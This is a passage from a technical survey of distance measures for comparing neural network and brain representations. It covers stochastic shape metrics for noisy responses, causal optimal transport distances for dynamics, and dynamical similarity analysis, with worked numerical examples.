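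CKA and the Procrustes distance can both miss the same difference between two networks, so their agreement does not show that the networks work alike. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits, with and without an extra loss that pushed neurons to specialize in single digits. Over 20 random seeds, CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 in both conditions. A Procrustes score was 0.950 without the extra loss and 0.941 with it, which was not a significant difference. However, a measure of how the neurons' tuning curves are organized fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialized networks also did worse on blurred images, although their accuracy on ordinary images was about the same.

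*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) reports a similar result for networks with one hidden layer trained to classify points in a plane. Networks that started from small random weights learned to stretch the plane near the class boundaries, while networks that started from large weights stayed close to their random starting point. The two kinds of network were nearly identical by the Procrustes score, and CKA and CCA also showed little difference between them. The paper's own measure, which compares how each network stretches the input space around every point, distinguished them.

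## Distances between networks with noisy responses

The measures so far use a single response to each input. But neurons in the brain respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and some artificial networks draw random numbers as they run. One can average the responses over many repeats of each input and compare the averages, but this leaves out the noise, which affects how well a later layer or brain region can tell two inputs apart.

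Suppose two networks, each with two neurons, respond to two inputs. In both networks the average responses are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the Procrustes distance between the networks is zero and their CKA is 1. Both have Gaussian noise with the same covariance for either input. This covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ in the "parallel" network, where the noise is strongest along the line joining the two averages, and $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ in the "perpendicular" network, where it is strongest at right angles to that line. The averages are 2 apart, and the standard deviation of the noise along the line between them is 2 in the parallel network and 1 in the perpendicular one. The best possible decoder therefore identifies the input correctly 69 per cent of the time from the parallel network and 84 per cent from the perpendicular one.

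Noise in real brains is also stronger in some directions than in others. *The geometry of masking in neural populations* reports recordings in which the strongest noise direction carried about 10 to 50 per cent of the variance and nearly coincided with the direction of the average response (the cosine of the angle between them was 0.8 to 1.0). For the next nine noise directions, the cosine was typically around 0.3.

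### One distribution per input, one rotation for all

Duong and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, extended shape metrics to such networks. Each input $i$ now yields a probability distribution over responses, $P_i$ in network $X$ and $R_i$ in network $Y$. A ground metric $\mathcal D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The stochastic shape metric combines these distances over the $M$ inputs after the best rotation or reflection:

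$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\mathcal D(P_i,\,R_iQ)^2},$$

where $R_iQ$ is the distribution of the responses in $R_i$ after multiplication by $Q$.

The same $Q$ applies to every input because the neurons are the same for every input. A separate rotation for each input could turn every average response to point in the same direction, and the arrangement of the inputs relative to one another would no longer affect the distance.

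This distance is a metric by the same proof as for generalized shape metrics, taking $g$ to be the root-mean-square of the ground distances over inputs. This $g$ satisfies the triangle inequality because $\mathcal D$ does and because the root-mean-square of a sum of two lists is at most the sum of their root-mean-squares. Any ground metric built from Euclidean distances between responses also meets the isometry condition.

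### Why Kullback–Leibler divergence fails

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the most familiar way to compare two distributions. It is the average, over samples from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of that distribution's probability to the other's. It does not change when both distributions are rotated together, but it is not a metric because it depends on the order of the two distributions. For example, if two one-neuron networks have Gaussian responses to some input with mean zero and variances 1 and 4, the divergence from the first to the second is 0.32, and in the other direction it is 0.81.

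Adding the two directions gives the Jeffreys divergence, which is symmetric, but neither it nor its square root obeys the triangle inequality:

| Variances | Jeffreys divergence | Its square root | 2-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 4 and 16 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 1 and 16 | 7.03 | 2.65 | 3 |

The two shorter steps add up to 2.12 under the square root, less than the direct distance of 2.65. The 2-Wasserstein distances, which here are differences between standard deviations, add up exactly to the direct distance.

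Another problem with KL divergence is that it can grow without limit as the noise disappears. For two Gaussians one unit apart, each with variance $s^2$, it equals $1/(2s^2)$. Their Wasserstein distance stays at 1, so a metric built on it smoothly approaches the ordinary Procrustes distance as $s$ shrinks. These faults matter less when only two items are compared. *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity* (Ye and Wei, 2026) uses the Jeffreys divergence to compare one population's responses to two stimuli, and shows that several standard distances between stimuli are special cases of it.

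### Gaussian noise and the weight on means and covariances

The 2-Wasserstein distance has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian. Let $x$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $r$ have mean $\nu$ and covariance $\Lambda$. However the two responses depend on each other, their mean squared distance is $\|\mu-\nu\|^2$ plus the mean squared distance between their noise. Only the second part depends on how one pairs the responses, and its smallest value is the squared Bures distance, so

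$$W_2^2=\|\mu-\nu\|^2+\mathcal B(\Sigma,\Lambda)^2.$$

The Bures distance reproduced the Procrustes distance when it compared kernel matrices, which have one row per input. Here it compares the two networks' covariances between neurons, separately for each input. The parallel and perpendicular networks have the same mean responses, and the squared distance between them before any rotation is $\mathcal B^2=(2-1)^2+(1-2)^2=2$.

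Duong and colleagues also vary how much each part counts. With a mean-covariance weight $\beta$ between 0 and 2 (they call it $\alpha$), the squared distance becomes

$$d_\beta(X,Y)^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\Big[\beta\,\|\mu_i-\nu_iQ\|^2+(2-\beta)\,\mathcal B(\Sigma_i,\,Q^\top\Lambda_iQ)^2\Big].$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the Wasserstein version. The distance depends only on the covariances at $\beta=0$ and only on the averages at $\beta=2$, where $d_2$ is $\sqrt{2/M}$ times the Procrustes distance between the averages.

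The two example networks are identical at both extremes. At $\beta=2$ they have the same averages. At $\beta=0$ a quarter turn changes $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, and nothing penalizes the turn. For a turn by an angle $\varphi$, the quantity to minimize is

$$2\beta(1-\cos\varphi)+(2-\beta)\left(10-2\sqrt{25-9\cos^2\varphi}\right).$$

| $\beta$ | Best turn | Squared distance | Distance |
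|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 79° | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 58° | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0° | 0 | 0 |

The networks differ in the direction of the noise relative to the averages, which neither $d_0$ nor $d_2$ can detect. An analyst who reports only these two distances would conclude that the networks match in both their averages and their noise, although one supports a much better decoder than the other. Duong and colleagues give their own example, in which the averages and the covariances favour different rotations. If a population's strongest noise lies along its average response, as in the masking recordings, a rotation that aligns the averages will also roughly align that part of the noise, so the two rotations should conflict less.

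### Computing the rotation

The deterministic Procrustes problem has an exact solution, but the stochastic one does not, because $Q$ also appears inside a Bures distance for each input. Duong and colleagues use the fact that a Bures distance is itself a Procrustes problem:

$$\mathcal B(\Sigma_i,Q^\top\Lambda_iQ)^2=\min_{U_i^\top U_i=I}\big\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}-U_i\Lambda_i^{1/2}Q\big\|_F^2.$$

This adds an orthogonal matrix $U_i$ for every input, but each unknown is easy to find when the others are fixed. The algorithm starts from some $Q$ and alternates between two steps.

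1. Hold $Q$ fixed and find the best $U_i$ for each input, from the singular value decomposition of $\Sigma_i^{1/2}Q^\top\Lambda_i^{1/2}$.
2. Hold every $U_i$ fixed and find the best $Q$. Each input contributes $N+1$ rows to a large matrix for $X$: its average response times $\sqrt\beta$, and the $N$ rows of $\Sigma_i^{1/2}$ times $\sqrt{2-\beta}$. The matrix for $Y$ has the same layout, with $U_i\Lambda_i^{1/2}$ in place of $\Sigma_i^{1/2}$. The ordinary Procrustes solution for these two matrices is the new $Q$.

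Neither step can increase the total, so it converges. This takes much more computation than comparing averages alone, because the first step requires a decomposition for every input in every round. For 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons, these decompositions take more than a trillion multiplications per round.

The algorithm may stop at a value larger than the true distance. For the two example networks at $\beta=1$, $Q=I$ seems a natural starting point because it aligns their averages perfectly. The first step then gives $U_i=I$ for both inputs. In the second step the cross-covariance is a multiple of $\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$, whose best rotation is again $Q=I$. The algorithm therefore stops at a squared distance of 2, although a 58-degree rotation gives 1.46. The starting point is not a local minimum, since any small rotation lowers the total, but the alternating steps leave $Q$ unchanged. Starting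 one degree away avoids this. Larger problems may also have true local minima, so it is safer to run the algorithm from several random rotations and keep the smallest result.

The algorithm computes each distance from an actual alignment, so apart from errors in the estimated means and covariances, it can only overstate the distance. If it overstates some distances more than others, the computed distances may violate the triangle inequality even though the true ones do not.

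### Energy distance and metric repair

Duong and colleagues offer a second ground metric, the energy distance, which does not assume Gaussian noise. Its square compares the typical distance between responses from different networks with the typical distance between two responses from the same network:

$$\mathcal E_q(P,R)^2=2\,\mathbb E\|x-r\|^q-\mathbb E\|x-x'\|^q-\mathbb E\|r-r'\|^q,\qquad 0<q<2.$$

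Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $r$ and $r'$ from $R$. If $P$ and $R$ are equal, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero. The distance is positive for any two different distributions, including pairs with the same mean and covariance, for which the Gaussian formula gives zero. This is no longer true at $q=2$, because the noise terms cancel and leave $2\|\mu-\nu\|^2$, the same as $\beta=2$ in the Gaussian family.

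One estimates it by averaging over pairs of recorded trials. With 50 trials per input in each network, there are 2,500 pairs between the networks for each input. The Wasserstein distance can also be computed from raw trials, but without the Gaussian assumption the number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

A rotation leaves the distances within each network unchanged, so only the first average depends on $Q$. At $q=1$, the best $Q$ minimizes a sum of lengths $\|x-rQ\|$ rather than squared lengths, a problem with no closed-form solution. One can divide each squared length by its current length, solve the resulting weighted Procrustes problem, update the weights and repeat. No round increases the sum, but the procedure may again stop at a poor alignment.

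Duong and colleagues follow this computation with metric repair, which changes the table of distances as little as possible until every triangle inequality holds. If the computed distances between three networks are 1, 1 and 3, the closest valid distances in the least-squares sense are 1.33, 1.33 and 2.67. A table for $K$ networks must satisfy $K(K-1)(K-2)/2$ inequalities, which is 470,547 for 99 networks and 2.9 billion for 1,800.

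Least-squares repair raises the two short distances in this example, although a failed alignment can only make a distance too long. It would be more accurate to lower only the long distance, from 3 to 2, because the true distances obey the triangle inequality and the outer networks are therefore at most $1+1=2$ apart. Replacing each distance with the length of the shortest path between the two networks, either direct or through other networks, makes this correction for every pair.

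### Toy networks, mice, autoencoders and image classifiers

Duong and colleagues first tested their metrics on 99 simulated networks with two neurons each. All had the same average responses, spaced along a diagonal line, but they differed in the strength of the noise and in the correlation between the two neurons' noise. Comparing only the averages gives a distance of zero for all 4,851 pairs. The covariance-only distance depends on the strength of the noise and the size of the correlation but not its sign, because it ignores reversals in the sign of one neuron's activity, which turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The sign matters for decoding because a positive correlation puts the noise along the line of averages, as in the parallel network. Any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 2 gives a metric that distinguishes all 99 networks.

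The second test used recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice. Each mouse saw 6 gratings (striped patterns at different orientations) and 119 natural scenes, with 50 repeats. Each recording contained 19 to 110 neurons, so Duong and colleagues reduced them all to 19 principal components. They also used shrinkage, which blends each estimated covariance with a simpler matrix to reduce the effect of sampling error.

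The third test covered 1,800 variational autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a probability distribution over a short code. They combined six training objectives, six strengths of regularization and 50 random starts. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every element of its code, so its responses are Gaussian by construction and their covariances don't have to be estimated. Duong and colleagues tried to predict a network's properties from those of its nearest neighbours. Stochastic distances predicted some properties, including training settings, more accurately than distances between averages did. This is plausible because the regularization acts partly on the noise. It penalizes codes whose distribution differs from a standard Gaussian, so a strong penalty pushes the variances towards 1. The collection also suits nearest-neighbour prediction, because each network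 has 49 others trained with the same settings.

The last test compared 339 ResNet-18 image classifiers trained with different amounts of Patch-Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to a square region of each training image. These classifiers are deterministic, so the test added noise to their inputs to make their responses vary. If that noise is weak, with variance $s^2$ per pixel, the response covariance is approximately $s^2J^\top J$, where $J$ records how much each neuron changes with each pixel. The covariance term therefore compares how strongly, and in which directions of activation space, the networks respond to small changes in an image. It does not compare which pixel changes cause those responses. Doubling $s$ quadruples this term and barely changes the term for the averages. A distance at $\beta=1$ depends on the noise level chosen for the test, so reports of such distances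 should state it.

Duong and colleagues conclude that the mice's noisy responses to gratings resembled those of untrained deep networks, and their responses to natural scenes resembled those of trained ones. This contrast is hard to interpret because there were only 6 gratings but 119 scenes. The centered averages for the gratings span at most 5 of the 19 dimensions. This leaves at least 14 dimensions, with at least 91 free angles, in which a rotation can match the covariances without moving the averages. The averages for the scenes can fill all 19 dimensions and so restrict the rotation much more. Repeating the comparison with random sets of 6 scenes would show how much of the contrast comes from the type of picture.

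### Few trials and non-Gaussian noise

Fifty trials give only a rough estimate of a 19-dimensional covariance. If the true noise had variance 1 in every direction, the estimated variances along the principal directions would range from about 0.14 to 2.6. Two recordings from the same population would differ by a squared Bures distance of about 4 per input, compared with a total noise variance of 19. A single rotation shared across inputs cannot remove these errors, because they differ from input to input. The estimated distance between two networks therefore includes sampling error, which shrinks with more trials.

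Shrinkage reduces this error but also reduces real differences. For example, moving $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ halfway towards the average variance, 2.5 in each direction, lowers their squared Bures distance from 2 to 0.46. The distance between two halves of a single network's trials gives a baseline for either problem.

Another approach is to pool trials across similar inputs, since noise at one orientation of a grating should resemble noise at a slightly different one. A Wishart process does this by modelling the mean and covariance as smooth functions of the stimulus. In simulations with 1,000 trials, Ye and Wei found that the errors of this method and a related one based on kernel regression grew substantially with the number of neurons.

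An alternative is flow matching, a technique from image generation. It trains a network to move random points from a simple starting distribution until they are distributed like the recorded responses. If the network can only shift, stretch and rotate the points, starting from a Gaussian gives a Gaussian fit. Without that restriction, the method can fit other distributions.

Ye and Wei tested both versions on recordings from six mice, each with 10,000 to 25,000 neurons and about 4,000 trials, reduced to 200 principal components. In all six, the unrestricted version assigned higher probability to held-out trials than every Gaussian method. It also had the highest average score over 32 recordings from the Allen Institute's survey of the mouse visual system. The Gaussian assumption is therefore measurably wrong for these data. But Ye and Wei compared stimuli only within each animal, so their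 results do not show how much dropping the assumption would change the distance between two animals. On simulated data from five Gaussian distributions in three dimensions, flow matching was no more accurate than specialized estimators such as shrinkage.

### Recording only some of the neurons

A recording captures a small sample of an animal's neurons, and noise too weak to detect in the sample can matter greatly in the whole population. Suppose two inputs change each neuron's average response by 0.1, and each neuron has independent noise of variance 1. Suppose also that all neurons share a weak fluctuation that moves them in the same direction as the change of input, with a variance a quarter as large as the squared change. The separation $d'$ between the inputs, in standard deviations, is then

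$$d'=\sqrt{\frac{0.01N}{1+0.0025N}}.$$

In a sample of 50 neurons, the shared fluctuation adds only 12.5 per cent to the noise variance along the relevant direction, which 50 trials could not reliably detect. In a population of 100,000 neurons, it limits $d'$ to 2, compared with about 32 for independent noise alone. Two animals could therefore look alike in a stochastic shape metric computed from small samples even if their full populations differ widely in what they encode.

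*Centered Kernel Distance* offers an estimator that aims to remove the noise rather than compare it, treating the recorded neurons as a random sample from a larger population. Its estimate of the squared distance between kernels is unbiased when the noise is independent across neurons and trials, even if some neurons are noisier than others. Averaging over $L$ repeats divides the noise variance by $L$, and the leading part of the estimator's error depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons but not on the noise. An appendix extends the analysis to noise correlated between neurons. No such correction exists in this form for the covariance term of $d_\beta$, where the noise is the quantity of interest.

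The stochastic shape metric treats the responses to each input as an unordered set of trials. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) calls it the Stochastic Shape Distance and proposes a successor for noise correlated over time.

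## Distances between noisy dynamics that respect the order of time

An analyst can apply the stochastic shape metric to activity over time by treating each moment as a separate input. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* (Lipshutz et al., 2024) does this to separate a network's recurrent dynamics (the influence of its own past activity) from its external input. But the metric compares one moment at a time, so it ignores how each response depends on the one before it. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (Nejatbakhsh et al.) proposes a distance that includes this dependence.

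### Same moments, different dynamics

Consider one neuron whose activity follows

$$x(t)=a\,x(t-1)+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;w(t),$$

where the $w(t)$ are independent standard normal variables and $x(1)$ is standard normal too. For every $a$ between 0 and 1, the activity has mean 0 and variance 1 at each moment. At $a=0.1$ the neuron forgets its past almost immediately, while at $a=0.9$ its activity drifts slowly. The stochastic shape metric gives these two neurons a distance of zero.

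The problem also arises in populations. If $x(t)=Ax(t-1)+b(t)+\Sigma(t)w(t)$, with recurrent matrix $A$, input $b$ and noise matrix $\Sigma$, the mean and covariance follow

$$m(t)=A\,m(t-1)+b(t),\qquad P(t)=A\,P(t-1)A^\top+\Sigma(t)\Sigma(t)^\top.$$

A change in $A$ can hide behind a change in $b$ in the first equation and behind a change in $\Sigma$ in the second. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues built three two-neuron systems on this principle: one with two stable resting points, one with a line of resting points and one with a single resting point. They tuned the inputs and noise until all three had the same means and covariances at every moment. (This works only if $P(t)-AP(t-1)A^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, since it has to be a noise covariance.)

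An obvious remedy is to treat a whole trajectory as one long vector and compute the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of trajectories. That distance does separate the two neurons above. But it treats the moments as interchangeable coordinates, so it overlooks when information becomes available. Take two processes with two time steps each, where $z$ is standard normal and $\varepsilon$ is small:

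$$A=(\varepsilon z,\;z),\qquad B=(0,\;z).$$

Process A might be a neuron that ramps up, and B one that stays silent until the last step. Pairing trajectories that have the same final value gives a mean squared difference of $\varepsilon^2$. This is the minimum, because the first step alone contributes that much under any pairing. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the distance is therefore 0.01. But dividing A's first value by $\varepsilon$ gives its second, whereas B's first value gives no information about its second.

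### Matchings that may not use the future

A coupling is a joint distribution of two processes $X$ and $Y$ that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. It is causal from $X$ to $Y$ if, for every time $t$ and every set $S$ of possible histories,

$$\mathbb P(Y_{1:t}\in S\mid X_{1:T})=\mathbb P(Y_{1:t}\in S\mid X_{1:t}).$$

A coupling of $X$ and $Y$ is causal from $X$ to $Y$ if, once we know $X$ up to any time $t$, its future gives no further information about $Y$ up to time $t$. It is bicausal if the same is true with $X$ and $Y$ swapped. The causal optimal transport distance, or adapted Wasserstein distance, is the smallest root-mean-square distance between trajectories over all bicausal couplings. "Causal" here refers only to this condition, not to interventions on a network such as silencing a neuron.

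Gunasingam and Wong (2024), in *Adapted optimal transport between Gaussian processes in discrete time*, quote an equivalent condition that is easier to use. Given any pair of histories, the next values of $X$ and $Y$ must form a coupling of their two conditional distributions. In the example, A's next value after the first step is fixed at $z$, and B's is still a fresh standard normal variable $z'$. The only coupling of a fixed value with a random one leaves them independent, so the second step costs $\mathbb E(z-z')^2=2$, and

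$$\text{ordinary squared distance}=\varepsilon^2,\qquad \text{adapted squared distance}=2+\varepsilon^2.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ordinary distance falls to zero and the adapted distance to $\sqrt2$.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues use the same example but give the adapted squared distance as $1+\varepsilon^2$ (in the units used here), and the 2025 conference version repeats this value. The value is wrong because a matrix factor in their appendix does not multiply back to A's covariance.

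### The formula for Gaussian processes

Any covariance matrix $C$ over time has a Cholesky factorization $C=LL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular. A Gaussian process with mean $a$ and covariance $C$ can then be written as $X=a+Lw$, where $w$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables, one per time step. Because $L$ is lower triangular, $X_t$ depends only on the noise up to time $t$. Let $Y=b+Mw'$ be a second process of this form.

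One can match the processes by correlating the noise terms $w_t$ and $w'_t$ at each step, with correlation $\rho_t$, and leaving the noise at different times independent. The mean squared distance is then

$$\|a-b\|^2+\|L\|_F^2+\|M\|_F^2-2\sum_t\rho_t\,(L^\top M)_{tt}.$$

The best choice is $\rho_t=1$ where $(L^\top M)_{tt}$ is positive and $\rho_t=-1$ where it is negative, which turns the last term into $-2\sum_t|(L^\top M)_{tt}|$. Working backwards from the final step, Gunasingam and Wong prove that no bicausal coupling does better when both covariances are invertible.

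The ordinary Wasserstein distance replaces the sum with the nuclear norm of the whole matrix $L^\top M$, by the lemma behind the Bures form of the Procrustes distance. For the two-step example,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}\varepsilon&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^\top M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm is 1 and the diagonal is zero. The only nonzero entry pairs A's noise at step 1 with B's noise at step 2, which a bicausal coupling does not allow.

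The theorem does not strictly cover this example because both covariances are singular, so the factors must be chosen carefully. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ is also a factor of B's covariance, and it would give a squared distance of only $\varepsilon^2$. It describes a process whose final value is determined at step 1, although the value observed at that step does not reveal it. *Nested Optimal Transport Distances* (2025) points out that in such cases the distance depends on the choice of factor, and that different factors correspond to different assumptions about what is known at each step. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues require every nonzero column to have a positive diagonal entry, which selects the right factors here.

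The example also shows how much the distance relies on tiny signals being clean. Add independent noise with standard deviation $\eta$ to the first step of both processes. The covariances are now invertible, and for small $\varepsilon$ the squared distance approaches $2-2\eta/\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\eta^2}$:

| Noise relative to signal, $\eta/\varepsilon$ | Adapted squared distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
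| 0.1 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

The size of the early signal matters only relative to the noise, so recording noise can hide a difference that exists in the underlying activity.

### Populations of neurons

With $N$ neurons and $T$ moments, the covariance $C_x$ has $NT$ rows and columns and records how every neuron at every moment varies with every other. Write $L_x$ for its Cholesky factor and $m_x(t)$ for the mean response, here a column vector. The distance of Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, with the mean-covariance weight $\beta$ of the previous section (their $\alpha$ is $2-\beta$), is

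$$d_\beta(x,y)^2=\min_{Q,R_1,\dots,R_T}\ \beta\sum_t\|m_x(t)-Qm_y(t)\|^2+(2-\beta)\,\big\|L_x-(I_T\otimes Q)\,L_y\,\mathrm{diag}(R_1,\dots,R_T)\big\|_F^2.$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R_t$ are orthogonal and $N\times N$. $Q$ aligns the neurons and is the same at every moment, so $I_T\otimes Q$ is a block-diagonal matrix with $T$ copies of $Q$. Each $R_t$ rotates the noise that drives the second system at time $t$. It can mix that noise across neurons but not across time, which keeps the matching causal. If a single rotation could act on all $NT$ noise terms, the result would be the ordinary Wasserstein distance. If neither system has correlations across time, the distance reduces to the stochastic shape metric.

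For a fixed $Q$, each $R_t$ solves an ordinary Procrustes problem. For fixed $R_t$, $Q$ also solves one, in which the mean responses and the blocks of the Cholesky factors are stacked together. The algorithm alternates between these two steps and, like the algorithm for noisy responses, can stop at a poor alignment.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues state without proof that the distance is a proper (pseudo-)metric, but the argument for generalized shape metrics carries over. The joint transformations by $Q$ and $R_1,\dots,R_T$ form a group, and each preserves Frobenius distances between the stacked means and factors. Aligning a process by $Q$ changes its Cholesky factor only by such a transformation, so symmetry and the triangle inequality follow. For non-Gaussian processes the distance is only a pseudo-metric, because two different processes can have the same means and covariances and therefore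 be at distance zero.

For several neurons, it is less clear that the distance is the true optimum over bicausal couplings. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues optimize over couplings that drive both systems with the same noise source. They knew of a proof that this gives the true optimum for single neurons, but of none for larger systems. The distance is a metric in either case.

### Experiments on motor activity and image generation

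On the three tuned systems, the causal distance separated all three, while the Procrustes distance between means and the stochastic shape metric did not.

A second test imitated the motor cortex, where activity that prepares a movement lies in directions that do not drive the muscles. One simulated system first accumulated a plan along a preparatory axis and then rotated it onto a readout axis. The other contained only a noisy copy of the readout. When Nejatbakhsh and colleagues scaled down the activity along the preparatory axis, the Procrustes distance and the stochastic shape metric fell towards zero, while the causal distance levelled off. The scaling also reduced the noise along that axis, so the plan was as easy to decode as before. With a fixed amount of recording noise, the causal distance would eventually fall too, as in the table above.

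The third test used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image matching a text prompt through a series of small steps. For each of ten prompts, such as "bird" and "robot", each version produced three sets of 60 trajectories in a space of 16,384 dimensions, which the analysis reduced to 10 principal components. Under both the causal distance and the stochastic shape metric, sets from the same prompt were closer than sets from different prompts, whichever version produced them. The Procrustes distance did not group the sets by prompt, and the average trajectories decoded into nearly indistinguishable images, so the information about the prompt was in the noise. Since the stochastic shape metric, the simpler of the two, did as well as the causal distance, the experiment does not show that accounting for the order of time helps.

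The sample was also small for estimating the full covariance. With 60 trajectories, the estimate has rank at most 59, and ten components per time point reach that limit by the sixth time point. Without regularization, the first six time points of the estimated process then appear to determine all later ones, in a way that varies randomly from one set of trajectories to the next. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues observed that the causal distances were larger and less variable in the diagonal blocks of their table and took this as a sign that the full covariance is informative, but sampling error could produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that estimating the covariance may require more trajectories than are available, and suggest assuming linear dynamics or a smoothly changing covariance.

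### Dynamical similarity analysis

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the rules by which systems evolve rather than the trajectories they produce. For each system, it fits a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one. No such matrix exists for the raw activity of a nonlinear system, but the system acts linearly on functions of its state, which is the idea behind the Koopman operator. DSA approximates those functions with delayed copies of the activity.

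1. Stack each moment's activity with that of several earlier moments, which gives a Hankel matrix.
2. Reduce the Hankel matrix to its $r$ strongest directions with a singular value decomposition.
3. Fit the $r\times r$ matrix $A_x$ that best predicts the next moment in those directions, and fit $A_y$ for the other system.
4. Find the orthogonal change of basis that brings the two matrices closest:

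$$d_{\mathrm{DSA}}(x,y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|A_x-QA_yQ^\top\|_F.$$

Turning $A$ into $QAQ^\top$ preserves Frobenius distances, so this is a metric between fitted matrices of the same size.

One-neuron systems show which differences DSA and the causal distance each detect. The table gives exact values for the process at the start of this section over ten time steps, with $\beta=1$ and no delays in DSA. In the second row, both neurons have $a=0.3$ and differ only in the standard deviation of the noise at each step.

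| Difference between the systems | Procrustes, means | Stochastic shape metric | Causal distance | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.1$ or $0.9$, same variance | 0 | 0 | 3.05 | 0.80 |
| Noise of 0.1 or 0.5, same $a$ | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

Simulations by Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, with three sets of 1,000 trajectories per system, showed the same pattern. They print the recursion with a minus sign, which would make the activity alternate, but they describe trajectories that become smoother as $a$ grows. DSA ignores the amount of noise by design, which helps when noise is a nuisance but is a defect when noise limits what the network can do. DSA also separated the two motor systems, and it separated the three tuned systems, but only with well-chosen numbers of delays and directions. It did not recover the prompts in the image experiment.

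Researchers have since extended DSA and applied it more widely, for example in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) and *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024).

### Does DSA detect equivalent dynamics?

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) object to the orthogonal change of basis. They consider two systems $f$ and $g$ to perform the same computation if they are conjugate, meaning that some one-to-one relabelling $h$ of states satisfies $h(f(x))=g(h(x))$ for every state $x$, so running $f$ and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then running $g$. A small DSA distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

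It is not necessary because most relabellings do not act as rotations. Consider the linear systems

$$A_x=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_y=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Replacing the first neuron's activity $x_1$ by $x_1-2.5x_2$ turns the first system into the second, so they are conjugate. Their DSA distance is 0.85, nearly as large as the norm of $A_x$ (1.03).

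It is not sufficient because two different systems can have the same operator up to rotation. Godara and colleagues use endless sequences of coin tosses and of three-sided dice rolls, which shift by one place at each time step. An infinite-dimensional rotation turns the Koopman operator of one shift into that of the other. But the systems differ, because $2^n$ coin sequences repeat every $n$ steps and $3^n$ dice sequences do, and relabelling one system as the other would have to preserve that number. The example concerns ideal operators, so better fitting would not remove the problem.

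Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), searches over a family of candidate relabellings. For each one, it computes the matrix $P$ that describes how the relabelling transforms the measured functions, then scores how closely $PA_x=A_yP$ holds.

The first tests used the logistic map, $f(x)=kx(1-x)$, at ten values of $k$ from 2, where it settles to a point, to 4, where it is chaotic. Godara and colleagues computed all pairwise distances, changed how they described one system in each pair without changing its dynamics, and checked whether the distances kept their pattern. As they distorted the state space more strongly, the correlation between the old and new distances fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA. When they described one system with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials, the correlation was 0.671 for DSA and 0.977 for CSA.

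A further test used delays, as DSA normally does, to compare simple contractions towards a point with distorted copies of themselves. CSA's distance between a system and its copy never exceeded about 0.08. DSA's distance, divided by the square root of the number of directions, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the distortion grew. The results average only over pairs of a system and its copy, so they do not show how either value compares with the distance between two contractions of different speeds.

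Godara and colleagues acknowledge that the tests favour CSA because its family of candidates always contained the true relabelling. For a recorded brain area or a large network, nobody knows which family to supply. The tested systems were also free of noise. Few analysts would deliberately describe two systems with different sets of functions, although delay-based fits can do so unintentionally. CSA is not a metric, so it cannot simply replace DSA in an analysis that clusters or embeds many systems.

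The objection also matters only to an analyst who wants the distance to ignore every relabelling of states. The causal distance would fail the same tests, because it too ignores only rotations and reflections of the neurons, and a nonlinear distortion of the state space changes the means and covariances it compares. Such a distortion should count as a difference when the analyst is asking what a linear readout could extract from the activity at each moment.

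## Estimating shape distances from a limited number of inputs

The distances so far compare two networks on one chosen set of inputs. Researchers usually care about a much larger population, such as all natural photographs, from which the chosen inputs are only a sample. Williams and colleagues define the true distance in their supplement by averaging over a probability distribution of inputs instead of summing over a list. For centered responses,

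$$d^2=\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_{XX}+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_{YY}-2\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*,\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_{XX}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_{YY}}},$$

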